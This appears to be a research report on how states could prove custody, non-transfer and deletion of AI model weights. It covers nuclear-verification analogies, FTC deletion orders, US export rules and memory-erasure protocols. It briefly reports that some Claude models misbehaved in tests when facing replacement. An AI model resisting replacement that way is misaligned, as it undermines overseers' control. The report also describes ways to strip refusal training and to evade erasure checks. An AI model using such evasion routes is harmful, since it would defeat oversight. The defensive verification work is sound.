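# Proving Custody, Non-Transfer and Deletion of AI Model Weights

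## Model weights and the three claims to be proved

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers store them as a file. Anyone with the file, suitable chips and a modest amount of code can run the model, and copying the file leaves no mark on the original. A state or company may claim that nobody has stolen its weights, that it has not given them to anyone, or that it has deleted them. A party that distrusts the claim has to decide what would count as proof. Research on this question draws on computer security, cryptography and the verification of nuclear treaties.

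### How training produces weights

Training starts from weights with more or less random values. A program feeds the model a batch of data, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that training sets hundreds of billions to trillions of weights in present systems, and stress that nobody can adjust these values by hand to give the model a chosen goal. A developer who lost every copy of the file would have to train the model again, because there would be no shorter description from which to rebuild it.

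Training a model costs much more than running it, so anyone who obtains the weights file avoids the larger expense. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation) for training, but then runs on a single cluster of only a few.

The holder of the weights can also change the model. Fine-tuning means continuing the training for a short while on a chosen set of data, which shifts the model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. Suppose the developer had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. No existing defence stops a determined attacker who has the weights from getting round such training, according to MIRI's *Summary* of methods for verifying AI agreements. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Berkeley group that argues for an international halt to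 the most advanced AI development.)

A trained model is usually stored as more than one file. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, often with the extra data needed to resume the run, so that they don't have to start over after a hardware failure. After deployment, each cluster that runs the model needs its own copy. Barnett lists standard training practice among the reasons deletion is hard to verify.

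### Why the question has become pressing

Proposals to limit AI development must specify what happens to existing models. The draft US–China agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a computation) but leave existing models in use. This avoids the problem of deletion only if the halt comes early enough. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once somebody has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments must control the running of models as well as their training.

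Barnett considers what happens if the halt comes after a dangerous model has been built. He argues that deleting the model would not settle the matter, because other states might have no feasible way to confirm that every copy was gone, even if it was. A state that had deleted every copy could then offer the same evidence as one that had secretly kept some.

Signatories also have a motive to cheat. Under most proposals, the limits would eventually end, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. A signatory that expects this has a reason to keep a copy of the weights to use when the limits end or a rival withdraws. Barnett, Scher and their co-authors all work at MIRI, and their urgency rests on an estimate of the danger that, they acknowledge, not all experts share. The difficulty of proving a deletion doesn't depend on that estimate.

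The rest of this report uses one example. A state has trained a model whose weights fill one terabyte, roughly the size Barnett gives for the largest openly published models. Copies are stored on the training cluster, at several sites that serve users, and in backups. The state pledges to delete the model and must convince a rival with good reason to distrust it that it has done so.

### Custody, non-transfer and deletion

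Three different claims are in play, and a party can satisfy one while failing another.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would make it false in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Custody | The state has continuous, documented control and can account for every copy | A backup drive that appears in no inventory |
| Non-transfer | No copy went to another party | An ally's laboratory runs the model |
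| Deletion | No copy remains | A drive in an official's safe |

A deletion claim is about the present, but whether it is true depends on what happened to earlier copies. If the state gave a copy to an ally last year and has since wiped every drive it owns, the model still exists. A non-transfer claim covers the whole period since training began, and it can be true however many copies the state keeps.

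Custody is the hardest of the three claims to maintain and the most useful. If the state could show that it had controlled every copy continuously since the first checkpoint, it would also have shown non-transfer, and deletion would only require destroying the copies on a list. But custody has to be established from that first checkpoint. If the rival's inspectors arrive on the day the agreement enters into force, they will not have observed the months before, and no amount of later work can rule out a copy made then, because it may have left no trace.

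### Who controls the evidence

Writers on verification call the party that claims compliance the prover and the party that needs convincing the verifier. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes the prover as trying to demonstrate credibly that it is following an agreement, while the verifier examines all available information and draws inferences. Under a mutual agreement, each state is both prover and verifier. The verifier can gather some information alone, by satellite or espionage, but a satellite image of a building reveals little about the files inside. The verifier needs the prover's cooperation to learn most of what matters about model weights.

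The verifier must decide how much cunning to assume. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, design for sophisticated, well-resourced states that try to subvert the checks. Harack and colleagues borrow the term "covert adversary" from cryptography for an actor that breaks the protocol only where it thinks it won't be caught. The term fairly describes the suspect in the running example, a state that will let inspectors in and answer their questions but keep a drive if it thinks they won't find it.

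This problem differs from ordinary security because the owner may be the violator. When an outsider tries to steal weights (exfiltration), the owner wants to prevent the loss. Its guards, cameras and access logs therefore serve the verifier's purpose too, and its account of an incident may be mistaken, but it has no built-in reason to lie. When the owner itself passes on a copy or keeps one back, the violator controls those same guards and logs. The owner decides which rooms the floor plan shows and may have written the logging software. It does not need to break in, because its staff handle the weights every day. Interviews with staff are also much weaker evidence because, as Harack and colleagues observe, in high-stakes cases the owner can keep witnesses away from inspectors or employ only people whose loyalty it trusts.

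The two problems also complicate each other. Harack and colleagues note that few if any institutions can withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states, so a state whose weights turn up abroad can plausibly claim they were stolen. Better security makes that claim less plausible, but it also keeps out foreign intelligence services, which might otherwise have been the verifier's best chance of learning about a hidden copy. An excellent security audit result is therefore good evidence against theft but almost no evidence against deliberate retention.

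### Hashes, keys and attestation

Three technical tools recur in proposals for closing the gap.

A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file, and changing any bit of the file changes the hash. The state could give its rival the hash of the weights without revealing the weights, and later show that the file on a particular drive matches it. A copy with one weight altered in its last decimal place would work just as well but have a different hash, so a search for the original hash would miss it.

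An encryption key is a string of bits that makes scrambled data readable again. Someone who copies an encrypted file without the key can't read it. Harack and colleagues describe a data centre whose outputs neither party could decrypt without the other's key. Controlling a large encrypted file therefore depends on controlling a few short keys, which are also files and are easier to copy.

An attestation is a chip's signed report of which code or data it is running. The chip signs with a private key that is supposed never to leave it, so that a distant verifier can check where the report came from. Scher and Thiergart point out, in discussing attestation of a chip's location, that anyone who extracts the private key can forge the reports. They also doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state, and in the running example such a state owns the chips.

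All of these tools let the rival learn something about a file or chip that the state has chosen to present. They can make the state's claims about that file or chip very hard to fake, but they provide much weaker evidence about whether there are others.

### Correctness and completeness

For decades, nuclear inspectors have called a declaration correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2013) says that under comprehensive safeguards agreements it must check both, so that it can give credible assurance that states divert no declared material and conduct no undeclared nuclear activities.

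In practice, IAEA inspectors historically started by verifying that a state's initial report was correct, according to an article in the agency's bulletin. In 1991 the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, according to a timeline by the U.S. Department of Energy (2021), and in 1995 the IAEA's board reaffirmed that safeguards agreements should be designed to verify completeness as well as correctness.

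Completeness has remained harder to verify. For 2024 the agency had the fullest set of legal powers in 137 states, including an additional protocol that gives it access to more information and more locations. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, it concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61 it could vouch only for the declared material because it was still evaluating possible undeclared material and activities, which is not an accusation against those states. The unfinished evaluations show how long checking for undeclared material takes, even for a well-established inspectorate looking for physical substances.

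*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), applies this distinction to AI. Under its framework, a verifier checks whether the declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules, and separately whether there are any undeclared uses, either inside known data centres or in hidden ones. The framework covers only large-scale computation, meaning thousands of chips over several months. Weights stored unused on a drive involve no computation, so a verifier could find no violations on either check and still know nothing about the drive in the official's safe.

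In the running example, the inspectors can establish correctness. The state lists its drives, and the inspectors check that each one holds the file with the agreed hash, then watch a machine shred the drives. But they can't see whether the list was complete.

### The burden of proving an absence

Harack and colleagues treat this as a general asymmetry in verification. It is often easy to show that something exists, but showing that something doesn't exist takes a lot of varied evidence and may still leave doubt. A state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, and they note that the established way to prove possession of a nuclear weapon is to detonate one. A state can also give a credible account of what one research team does, but it will struggle to show that no other team is doing forbidden work. It can produce its laws, and even records of their enforcement, without proving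 that it isn't secretly breaking them.

They describe three ways in which inspectors cope, which apply to weights to different degrees. Verification starts from declared objects, sites and people, since these are limited in number and the prover has made concrete claims about them. This works well for weights because the state can declare its drives, its data centres and the staff who had access. Verifiers also look for omissions and inconsistencies, which both exposes cheating and discourages it. This works only partly for weights, because a whistleblower or an intercepted message could reveal a hidden copy, but a copy that nobody runs creates few opportunities for either.

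The remaining method relies on scarcity. If the prohibited activity needs an input whose total quantity is known, then the more of it the verifier can account for, the less is left for violations. This works for plutonium, because a kilogram in one vault cannot also be in another. It also works for computing power, although Harack and colleagues note that secret chip production would make the total wrong. It does not work for model weights, because copying a terabyte leaves the original intact and uses only some storage, which is cheap and has countless innocent uses. Their report says that controlling data in general is possible in theory, but that credibly showing nobody has copied it is extremely difficult. A state with a second copy elsewhere can follow any erasure procedure exactly on the first, so no procedure confined to the declared copies can prove deletion.

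Arms control has never offered certainty, and it would be a mistake to demand it. Harack and colleagues quote George Shultz, the US secretary of state, who testified in 1988 about the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." He still judged the treaty's layers of checks effective. But each hidden missile adds only one weapon to an arsenal, so a small evasion gives a small advantage. One hidden copy of the weights is the entire model, and its holder can make as many more copies as the available chips can run.

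## What a pledge to delete or not transfer must list

Suppose the agreement in the running example obliges the state only to delete "the model". The state wipes the one-terabyte file from every drive but keeps a compressed copy, two late checkpoints and a version that its engineers fine-tuned for chemistry. It could argue that none of these is the model, and its rival could cite nothing in the agreement to show otherwise. The two sides can't judge whether a declaration is complete until they agree on what it must list. US regulators have faced this drafting problem twice, when they ordered companies to delete models and when they restricted the export of weights. Their wording is the best available guide to what a treaty would need to specify.

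### The files and what a cheat could recover from them

The items below differ mainly in how much a cheat would still have to spend to get back to a working model.

| Item | What it holds | What a cheat could recover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final weights | The finished model | The whole model, at once |
| Checkpoints and optimizer state | Earlier snapshots, with the data needed to resume training | A nearly finished model, and the means to train it further |
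| Quantized copies | The same weights with fewer bits per number | Most of the ability, in a smaller file with a different hash |
| Fine-tuned versions | The weights after some further training | The general ability plus a specialism |
| Adapters | A small file of corrections to the weights | Nothing alone, but a specialised model when combined with the original |
| Distilled models | A separate model trained on the original's outputs | Part of the ability, in a file that need not share any numbers with the original |
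| Backups | Copies of any of the above | Whatever was there on the day of the backup |
| Copies on serving machines and with cloud partners | The weights, often in pieces across many chips and drives | The whole model, if someone keeps every piece |
| Training data and code | The recipe | A similar model, at the full cost of training |
| Stored outputs | Past answers to users and test questions | Material for distillation |

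The pledge should list optimizer state. Common training programs keep two running averages of recent adjustments for each weight and use them to decide how far to move that weight next. Running the model doesn't require these averages, so a drafter thinking only about use might leave them out. But a country that kept a late checkpoint with its optimizer state could resume training and end up with a better model than the one it deleted.

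A pledge to delete a model's weights must list its adapters, even though they are small. Engineers often adapt a model by training a correction to its weights and leaving the originals unchanged. If W is a table of weights, the correction is the product of two much thinner tables, B and A, and the adapted model uses W + BA. The adapter file contains only B and A, and can be less than a hundredth of the size of the model. To make the adapted model run faster, engineers may add BA to W and store the merged result. A state that deleted W but kept the merged file and the adapter could subtract BA to recover W, apart from small rounding errors.

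A state that secretly keeps training data and code has no model until it repeats the training run, and the framework by Baker and colleagues is meant to detect computing on that scale. A treaty that limits computing effectively could therefore require states to declare their data and code but not to delete them. Deletion would be hard to enforce anyway, because much of the data is copied from the public web. Stored outputs are harder to deal with because training a new model on them, known as distillation, can take far less computing than the original training, although experiments differ on how much ability carries over.

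### Deletion orders against companies

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has ordered companies to destroy models built on data they had obtained or used unlawfully. Everalbum, the developer of a photo app called Ever, settled such a case in 2021. According to Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021), this appears to be the first settlement in which the FTC required a company to delete what it had developed from the data as well as the data itself. The order called this "Affected Work Product", meaning "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from the app's users. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, called the requirement an "important course correction". According to the JOLT Digest of Harvard's law and technology journal, he contrasted it with earlier settlements in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid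 $5 billion but both kept the algorithms. Everalbum also accepted twenty years of reporting and compliance duties, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*.

The next order concerned WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-management app that children used. A court approved the settlement on 3 March 2022, according to the FTC. The order used the same term, this time for models or algorithms developed wholly or partly from personal information collected from children through the Kurbo programme. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) reports that the companies had ninety days to destroy these models and algorithms and to confirm the destruction in a written statement "sworn under penalty of perjury".

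For the underlying data, the companies also had to describe how they had notified parents and state how many accounts had received notice, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022). The order forbade them to disclose, use or benefit from children's information collected before it took effect. A ban on benefiting usefully supplements a duty to delete because each use of a hidden copy violates the ban again.

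In December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to an order over its use of facial recognition in shops, and a judge signed it the following February. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) gave the company forty-five days to destroy the photos and videos involved and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". Rite Aid, too, had to swear that it had destroyed them.

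Rite Aid's order also covered copies held by others. Within sixty days, the company had to identify every third party that had received the images or anything derived from them, send each one the complaint and the order, instruct it to delete the material and demand written confirmation. It then had ten days to forward each reply to the FTC. Of the three orders, this one comes closest to a rule for cloud partners, but it has two gaps that a treaty would need to close. The duty to trace recipients excluded government entities, so Rite Aid did not have to ask a police department to delete its copies or confirm deletion. Rite Aid also had only to demand confirmation, because it could not force an outside company to reply.

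"In whole or in part" is the important phrase in all three orders. It defines what is forbidden by its origin, so altering a model's file doesn't exempt it. A quantized or fine-tuned copy of a face-recognition model is still developed from the same faces. It is less clear whether the orders cover a distilled model, because its developer could argue that it was trained on another model's answers and never on the photos. The Rite Aid order's word "derived" covers that case more clearly than "developed using".

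A treaty that borrowed the formula and banned anything derived wholly or partly from the named weights would be too broad for a widely used language model. People publish the model's answers on the web, and developers train later models on that text. Read literally, the formula would therefore cover most new models. Every signatory would then be in breach, and the rival could not tell a serious violation from an accidental one. The drafters would have to specify how much of a model must derive from the named weights for the ban to apply.

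### The export rule of January 2025

In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses sensitive exports for the US Commerce Department, added the "parameters" of the most advanced models to its list of controlled goods as ECCN 4E091. It defined a parameter as "any value learned during training", which covers weights and the smaller sets of learned numbers that go with them. The entry applied to models trained with 10^26 or more operations, a hundred times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for new training runs.

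The count of operations included fine-tuning and other later training, but not collecting and selecting the data. For weights produced abroad, under an accompanying note, the entry still covered a model after fine-tuning, quantization or other modification, so a compressed copy remained controlled. A smaller model distilled from a controlled one seems to have fallen outside the control if its own training stayed under the threshold, because the Bureau measured the computing that went into a model, regardless of which model it was derived from.

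The Bureau exempted several kinds of model:

- It did not control weights that someone had already published.
- It also left out published weights that a developer had trained further, up to a limit of 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the computing needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.
- Closed models less capable than the best published one were exempt too, on the reasoning that nobody would bother to divert them.

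The limit on further training puts a figure on how much change turns an uncontrolled model into a controlled one, which the FTC's formula leaves open. The exemption for weaker closed models is less suited to a treaty, because more closed models drop off the controlled list each time a developer publishes a stronger model. A signatory could therefore shrink its own obligations by publishing stronger models.

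The rule required a licence to export weights from the United States, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. The Bureau would presume approval for eighteen allies and partners, and denial almost everywhere else. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of those eighteen places needed no licence if they adopted specified security measures, unless the weights would be stored in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

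These provisions depend on where the file is, whereas the claim of non-transfer in the running example concerns who holds it. An American company that moved weights to its own servers abroad was exporting them, even if no other party received a copy. Giving the same weights to another American company within the United States normally did not count as an export. A treaty between rivals would need to cover both cases, because inspectors could not see a copy on an ally's soil or one held by a domestic contractor.

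Two other routes stayed largely open. The rule placed no new restrictions on foreign customers who used a model through an application programming interface, which returns answers but keeps the weights on the developer's machines, so they could still collect outputs for distillation. The licence requirement also did not apply when companies based in the United States or the listed countries gave their own foreign employees access to the weights. The Bureau did add a warning sign to its guidance for cloud companies. A provider that helped train a controlled model for a customer headquartered outside the listed countries should ask whether the customer meant to export the weights, but it was only expected to ask, and the customer could lie.

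Nobody tested these definitions in practice. Companies were to begin complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, and GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that it was still legally in effect a year later. A new rule rescinded it on 19 November 2026 and removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

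The replacement covers chips and remote access to them. Among other things, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). US export law has gone back to controlling scarce chips and no longer lists model weights, which are easy to copy.

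### A promise to keep the weights

Some developers have reasons other than cheating to preserve a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that it deploys for significant internal use from then on. Anthropic cites users' attachment to particular models, the value of old models for research, the possibility that models have interests of their own, and tests in which some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement.

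Under a deletion treaty that covered those models, Anthropic's government would have to make the company break this promise. If the treaty left the matter open, a state could use the promise as an innocent explanation for any copy that inspectors found. The Rite Aid order allowed for conflicting duties by requiring Rite Aid to delete the material "unless prohibited by law". That exception works for a company because a company doesn't write the law, but a state could pass a statute requiring the preservation of historic models and then cite it as its reason for keeping them.

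A treaty would do better to state that the duty to delete overrides any other promise or law, and to limit which models that duty covers. Most retired models are weaker than current ones, so a capability threshold would exempt many of them. If somebody insists on preserving a dangerous model, the parties could allow one encrypted copy under joint control. The rival might even want this copy as a reference for recognising altered versions, because a hash of the deleted file can't identify them. But the state would have to prove continuous custody of the copy for as long as it existed, and the parties could no longer describe the model as deleted.

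### Sworn statements and compliance

Under the WW and Rite Aid orders, the evidence that each company had deleted its models was its own sworn statement. The deletion provision in the Rite Aid order did not require anyone to inspect a drive, even though the FTC had just accused Rite Aid of violating an earlier data security order. Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied that accusation.

An executive has good reason not to sign a lie, because perjury is a crime and a US court can order a company to hand over its records and order its employees to testify. But companies have still certified deletions that never happened. An honest executive can also sign a false statement because she doesn't know that an engineer took a copy home. The state in the running example has less to fear from lying, since its rival can't prosecute the official who signs.

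A precise list would still help the rival if it ever found something. If an inspector found a merged adapter file in a laboratory, the file would be a breach under a treaty that named merged files, whereas a treaty that said only "the model" would leave the two sides arguing over whether the file counted.

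## Formal results on proving erasure

Cryptographers have looked for protocols that give stronger evidence of erasure than a sworn statement. A protocol is a fixed exchange of messages after which the verifier accepts or rejects. For ordinary files, no protocol can prove that the prover kept no copy, but cryptographers have obtained several positive results by adding an assumption about memory, communication or physics. These results are useful for model weights only if the parties to a treaty could make the assumption true.

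### Why messages alone cannot prove deletion

The state in the running example could be honest or cheating. If it is honest, it has the weights only on its declared machines. When its rival demands deletion, it erases them and answers the rival's questions as the protocol prescribes. If it is cheating, it copied the weights to a drive a week before the demand and put the drive in a safe. It then carries out the protocol on its declared machines exactly as an honest state would.

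1. When the protocol starts, the declared machines hold the same data in both cases, because copying a file doesn't change the original.
2. Every message the state sends depends only on the contents of those machines, the messages it has received and any random numbers the protocol calls for. The drive in the safe affects none of these.
3. Any given record of the exchange is therefore exactly as likely to come from the cheating state as from the honest one.
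4. The rival has only this record to go on, so it accepts the cheating state with the same probability as the honest one.

If honest states pass a test 99% of the time, so do cheating states, and a stricter test fails both equally often. The argument holds however much computing power the rival has and however clever its questions are. Encryption and digital signatures don't help, since the cheating state has every key the honest state has. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf (2019), in *Proving Erasure*, reach the same conclusion about a server that stores a customer's files. With classical data (ordinary rather than quantum bits), the server can't prove that it kept no backup, because copying is undetectable.

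A cheater must copy the data unnoticed and store the copy somewhere the protocol does not reach. Some researchers have therefore tried to eliminate the storage space by filling a device's memory until there is no room for the old data. Others have tried to prevent copying by writing the data in quantum states that nobody can duplicate.

### Filling the memory

A proof of secure erasure is a protocol by which a device shows that it has overwritten its memory. Perito and Tsudik proposed the first software-only version in 2010 as a way to clean small embedded devices before installing new software. The verifier can't trust an infected device's reports about itself, but it knows how much memory the device has, so it sends that much fresh random data and then requires the device to return it.

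This works because random data can't be compressed. Suppose the device has n bits of memory and secretly keeps s bits of old data. That leaves n − s bits for the verifier's string, so the device can reproduce at most 2^(n−s) of the 2^n strings the verifier might have sent. Its chance of passing is therefore at most 2^(−s), which is less than one in a million if it keeps twenty bits.

Perito and Tsudik have the device return a short keyed hash of the data, because returning all the data would double the traffic. The last bits to arrive serve as the key, so the device has to store everything until then. If it had the key from the start, it could hash the data as it arrived and discard it. Their security argument is informal and does not specify what properties the hash must have, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025). Karame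 and Li later proposed a more efficient variant, also without a formal proof.

Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs (2011) removed the need to send so much data. In their protocol the verifier sends a short random seed, and the device computes the data that fills its memory. A cheating device could then keep the seed, discard the fill and recompute whatever the verifier asked for, so the design has to make recomputing slow. The fill consists of labels attached to the nodes of a graph. Each node v has "parents" p₁ to pₖ, and its label is

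L(v) = H(v, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ)),

where H is a hash function. Nobody can compute a label without first having the labels of all its parents.

The security proof models the device's computation of the graph's labels as a pebble game. A pebble on a node means that the device has that node's label in memory, and the player may place one only when all the node's parents have pebbles. The number of pebbles in use represents memory, and the number of moves represents time. On a well-chosen graph, a player with too few pebbles needs far more moves. A device that reserved space for old data would therefore answer late, and the verifier would reject its answer.

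The computing time in this protocol grows with the square of the memory size. Karvelas and Kiayias (2014) reduced this to slightly more than proportional growth, but their proof guarantees erasure of only one thirty-second of the memory, or about 31 gigabytes on a one-terabyte device.

### An accomplice outside the device

All these protocols assume that the device is isolated while it answers. Otherwise it could keep its old data, forward each question to another machine that holds the fill, and relay the replies. Perito and Tsudik enforced isolation by jamming the radio signals of every other device nearby. In *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, Trujillo-Rasua (2019) objects that attackers can get around selective jamming and that such jamming may be illegal in some wireless bands.

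Trujillo-Rasua studied how much isolation a protocol needs. Under standard assumptions, no protocol can resist an accomplice who may be at zero distance from the verifier, but for any minimum distance greater than zero, some protocol can. The proof uses a symbolic model, which treats messages as ideal objects and assigns no probabilities to attacks. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) found an attack not covered by this analysis, in which a cheating device can, as the questions come in, free the parts of its memory that no later question could reach.

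They then gave the first protocols with proven limits on a cheat's chance of success when the device is free to talk to an accomplice. They assume only that this communication is slow. Each run has three stages:

- The device fills its memory with blocks that the verifier sends or that it computes from a seed.
- The verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks, one at a time, and measures how long each answer takes.
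- The verifier accepts only if every answer is correct and every one arrived within the time limit.

The time limit is too short for the device to consult a distant machine. In the versions that compute the fill, the graph is also depth-robust, which means it still contains long chains of nodes after many nodes are removed. Recomputing a missing label then takes so many hashes in a row that the device misses the limit.

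The more questions the verifier asks, the more memory it can be sure the device has erased. A device that lacks a fraction f of the fill, and can neither fetch nor recompute it in time, passes r questions with probability (1 − f)^r. If a tenth is missing, the device passes 71 questions with probability about 0.0006. Using the proven bounds, Gil-Pons and colleagues similarly find that 71 questions guarantee that the device has erased 90% of its memory, with at most a one in a thousand chance that the verifier is fooled. A guarantee of 99% would take hundreds of questions.

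In the 2024 result, Bursuc and colleagues give the accomplice unlimited memory, which is the detail that matters most for model weights. The accomplice may hold a complete copy of the old data before, during and after the protocol, and the theorem remains true because it concerns only what is left on the device.

### What happens on real hardware

Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven of these protocols on three Texas Instruments microcontrollers. A laptop about a metre away acted as the verifier over Bluetooth. They erased 2 kilobytes on each of the two slower devices and up to 8 kilobytes on the fastest. The times below are in seconds, using the fastest hash function for each device.

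| Protocol | Isolation needed | Memory guaranteed erased | F5529, 2 KB | FR5994, 2 KB | CC2652, 8 KB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perito and Tsudik | Yes | All, but no formal proof | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.2 |
| Karame and Li | Yes | All, but no formal proof | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.3 |
| Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs | Yes | All | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | Yes | 1/32 | 16.7 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
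| 2024 protocol, random data sent | No | 90% | 6.8 | 6.8 | 29.7 |
| 2024 protocol, graph | No | 90% | 31.1 | 13.3 | 8.7 |
| 2024 protocol, lighter graph | No | 90% | 18.3 | 9.3 | 7.2 |

No protocol was fastest in every test. Although the CC2652 was the fastest chip, sending it the random data was slow because its newer version of Bluetooth adds more overhead to each message. The quadratic protocol did well because 8 kilobytes is so little. The choice of hash function had a large effect on speed. On the FR5994, the 2024 graph protocol took 13.3 seconds with a hash built on the chip's encryption circuit and 223.4 seconds with Ascon, a hash designed for small devices. The faster hash is unpublished, and nobody has analysed it thoroughly. The experiments measured only speed, and the guarantees in the table come from the theory.

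An AI server has over a hundred million times as much memory as these tests erased. *Memory Wipes*, by the engineering firm Amodo Design, reports experiments that tried to apply the 2024 graph method to Nvidia H200 chips and the server around them. Filling 130 gibibytes takes about 4.4 billion labels of 32 bytes each, but the device has to compute some 9.1 trillion, because most serve only as steps towards labels that are hard enough to recompute. Computing them all would take 61 hours at the measured speed of the server's main processor.

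The engineers cut this time by dividing the memory into chunks, each with its own smaller graph. A smaller graph is quicker to compute, but its missing labels are also quicker to recompute, which limits how small it can be. The engineers assumed that a cheat has one millisecond to respond. The processor computes 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 in that time, and they chose graphs in which replacing a missing label takes at least 65,536 hashes, 1.6 times as many. A state with hidden hardware that hashed twice as fast would overcome this margin unless the verifier set a tighter time limit or used larger graphs.

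Scaling up from these measurements, Amodo Design estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes without its disks and could take more than 24 hours with them. The firm's test drive was rated at 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 gibibytes and averaged only 160 mebibytes a second over the whole terabyte. The firm also corrected an earlier version of the post, which had left out part of the security requirement, so the figures may well change again.

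### A proof for one server

For example, a server with eight AI chips of 141 gigabytes each has 1.128 terabytes of chip memory. The one-terabyte model from the running example fits in this memory, and the state says it has deleted the model. The rival sends 1.128 terabytes of random data, which takes 23 seconds over a link of 400 gigabits a second, and then asks for randomly chosen blocks.

If the state had kept the whole model on the chips, it would have had room for only 11% of the random data, and it would answer all ten questions correctly less than once in a billion attempts. Detecting a smaller remnant takes more questions. To have a 99.9% chance of detecting one gigabyte of old data, the rival must ask roughly 7,800 questions, which takes about eight seconds at a millisecond each.

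At this size, the weaker guarantees leave enough memory unaccounted for to hold model weights. A proof that covers 90% of the memory leaves out 113 gigabytes, enough for a smaller model or a large part of this one. The guarantee that covers one thirty-second of the memory leaves out 1.093 terabytes, so the state could pass with the entire model still in place.

A successful proof establishes that the chips' memory held the rival's random data and almost nothing else during the questioning. For this to hold, the rival must confirm the memory's true capacity by other means, because a chip with undeclared memory could store both the random data and the model. It must also check that the test covers the server's ordinary memory and disks, and that no other machines are helping. A state that wiped its servers one after another could move the model ahead of the inspectors, so Amodo Design requires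 a simultaneous wipe of the whole system.

Inside a data centre, timing may not be enough to rule out help from the next server in the rack. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft published by MIRI, estimates that a server reads its own memory in 70 to 200 nanoseconds and a neighbour's in one or two microseconds. Both reads would finish within a time limit of a millisecond. A verifier's probe placed right beside the server should detect the difference, but to Cankaya's knowledge nobody has demonstrated this. The alternative is to unplug the cables that connect the server to its neighbours.

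Even if the rival does all of this correctly, it gets the same result whether or not the drive in the official's safe exists, because the drive doesn't affect the server's memory, its answers or their timing. An engineer can plug the drive in afterwards, and at the speeds manufacturers quote for fast drives, the whole model would be back on the chips in about two minutes.

### Wiping clusters again and again

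Proofs of erasure may be more useful against a copy that someone wants to run. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer considers an agreement that lets developers serve approved models but not train new ones. The suspected cheat has about 5% of its computing power in a secret data centre. It uses its declared servers to generate practice answers for a new model, secretly trains on the best ones, and sends each updated checkpoint back to the declared servers.

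If inspectors limit the servers' connections to 100 kilobytes a second, a three-gigabyte checkpoint takes about eight hours to arrive. Wiping the servers every few minutes would destroy the partial copy long before it was complete. After each wipe, the developer would reload the approved model through a fast channel reserved for files on an agreed list.

The wipes would have to be very thorough. In Clymer's example, a rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each has 19.2 terabytes of memory, and a one-gigabyte model could hide in 0.005% of it. The inspectors would therefore need to account for more than 99.99% of the memory. Clymer rates the method as "maybe impractical" because the inspectors may not know enough about the hardware to account for that much of it, and some of the memory may be invisible to them. The operating system and drivers that carry out the wipe also need memory. Amodo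 Design expects to get this below one gibibyte, which is about the size of the hidden model in Clymer's example.

Speed is a bigger obstacle, because operators cannot run a 43-minute wipe every few minutes. If they gave up 10% of their working time, they could wipe about once every seven hours. Between wipes, a link of 100 kilobytes a second would carry 2.3 gigabytes. That is most of the three-gigabyte checkpoint, and a cheat who split its model into smaller independent parts could deliver several of them. Cankaya also estimates that a wipe takes tens of minutes for working memory and hours for built-in disks. Moving the disks out of the servers would help, but inspectors would then have to watch them separately.

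Even a perfect schedule of wipes leaves the master copy in the secret data centre. The wipes can keep that copy off the declared chips, provided that inspectors also control what the operators load afterwards. This is useful for a pledge of deletion, because a state that can't run its hidden model on most of its chips gains less from keeping it.

### Quantum certificates of deletion

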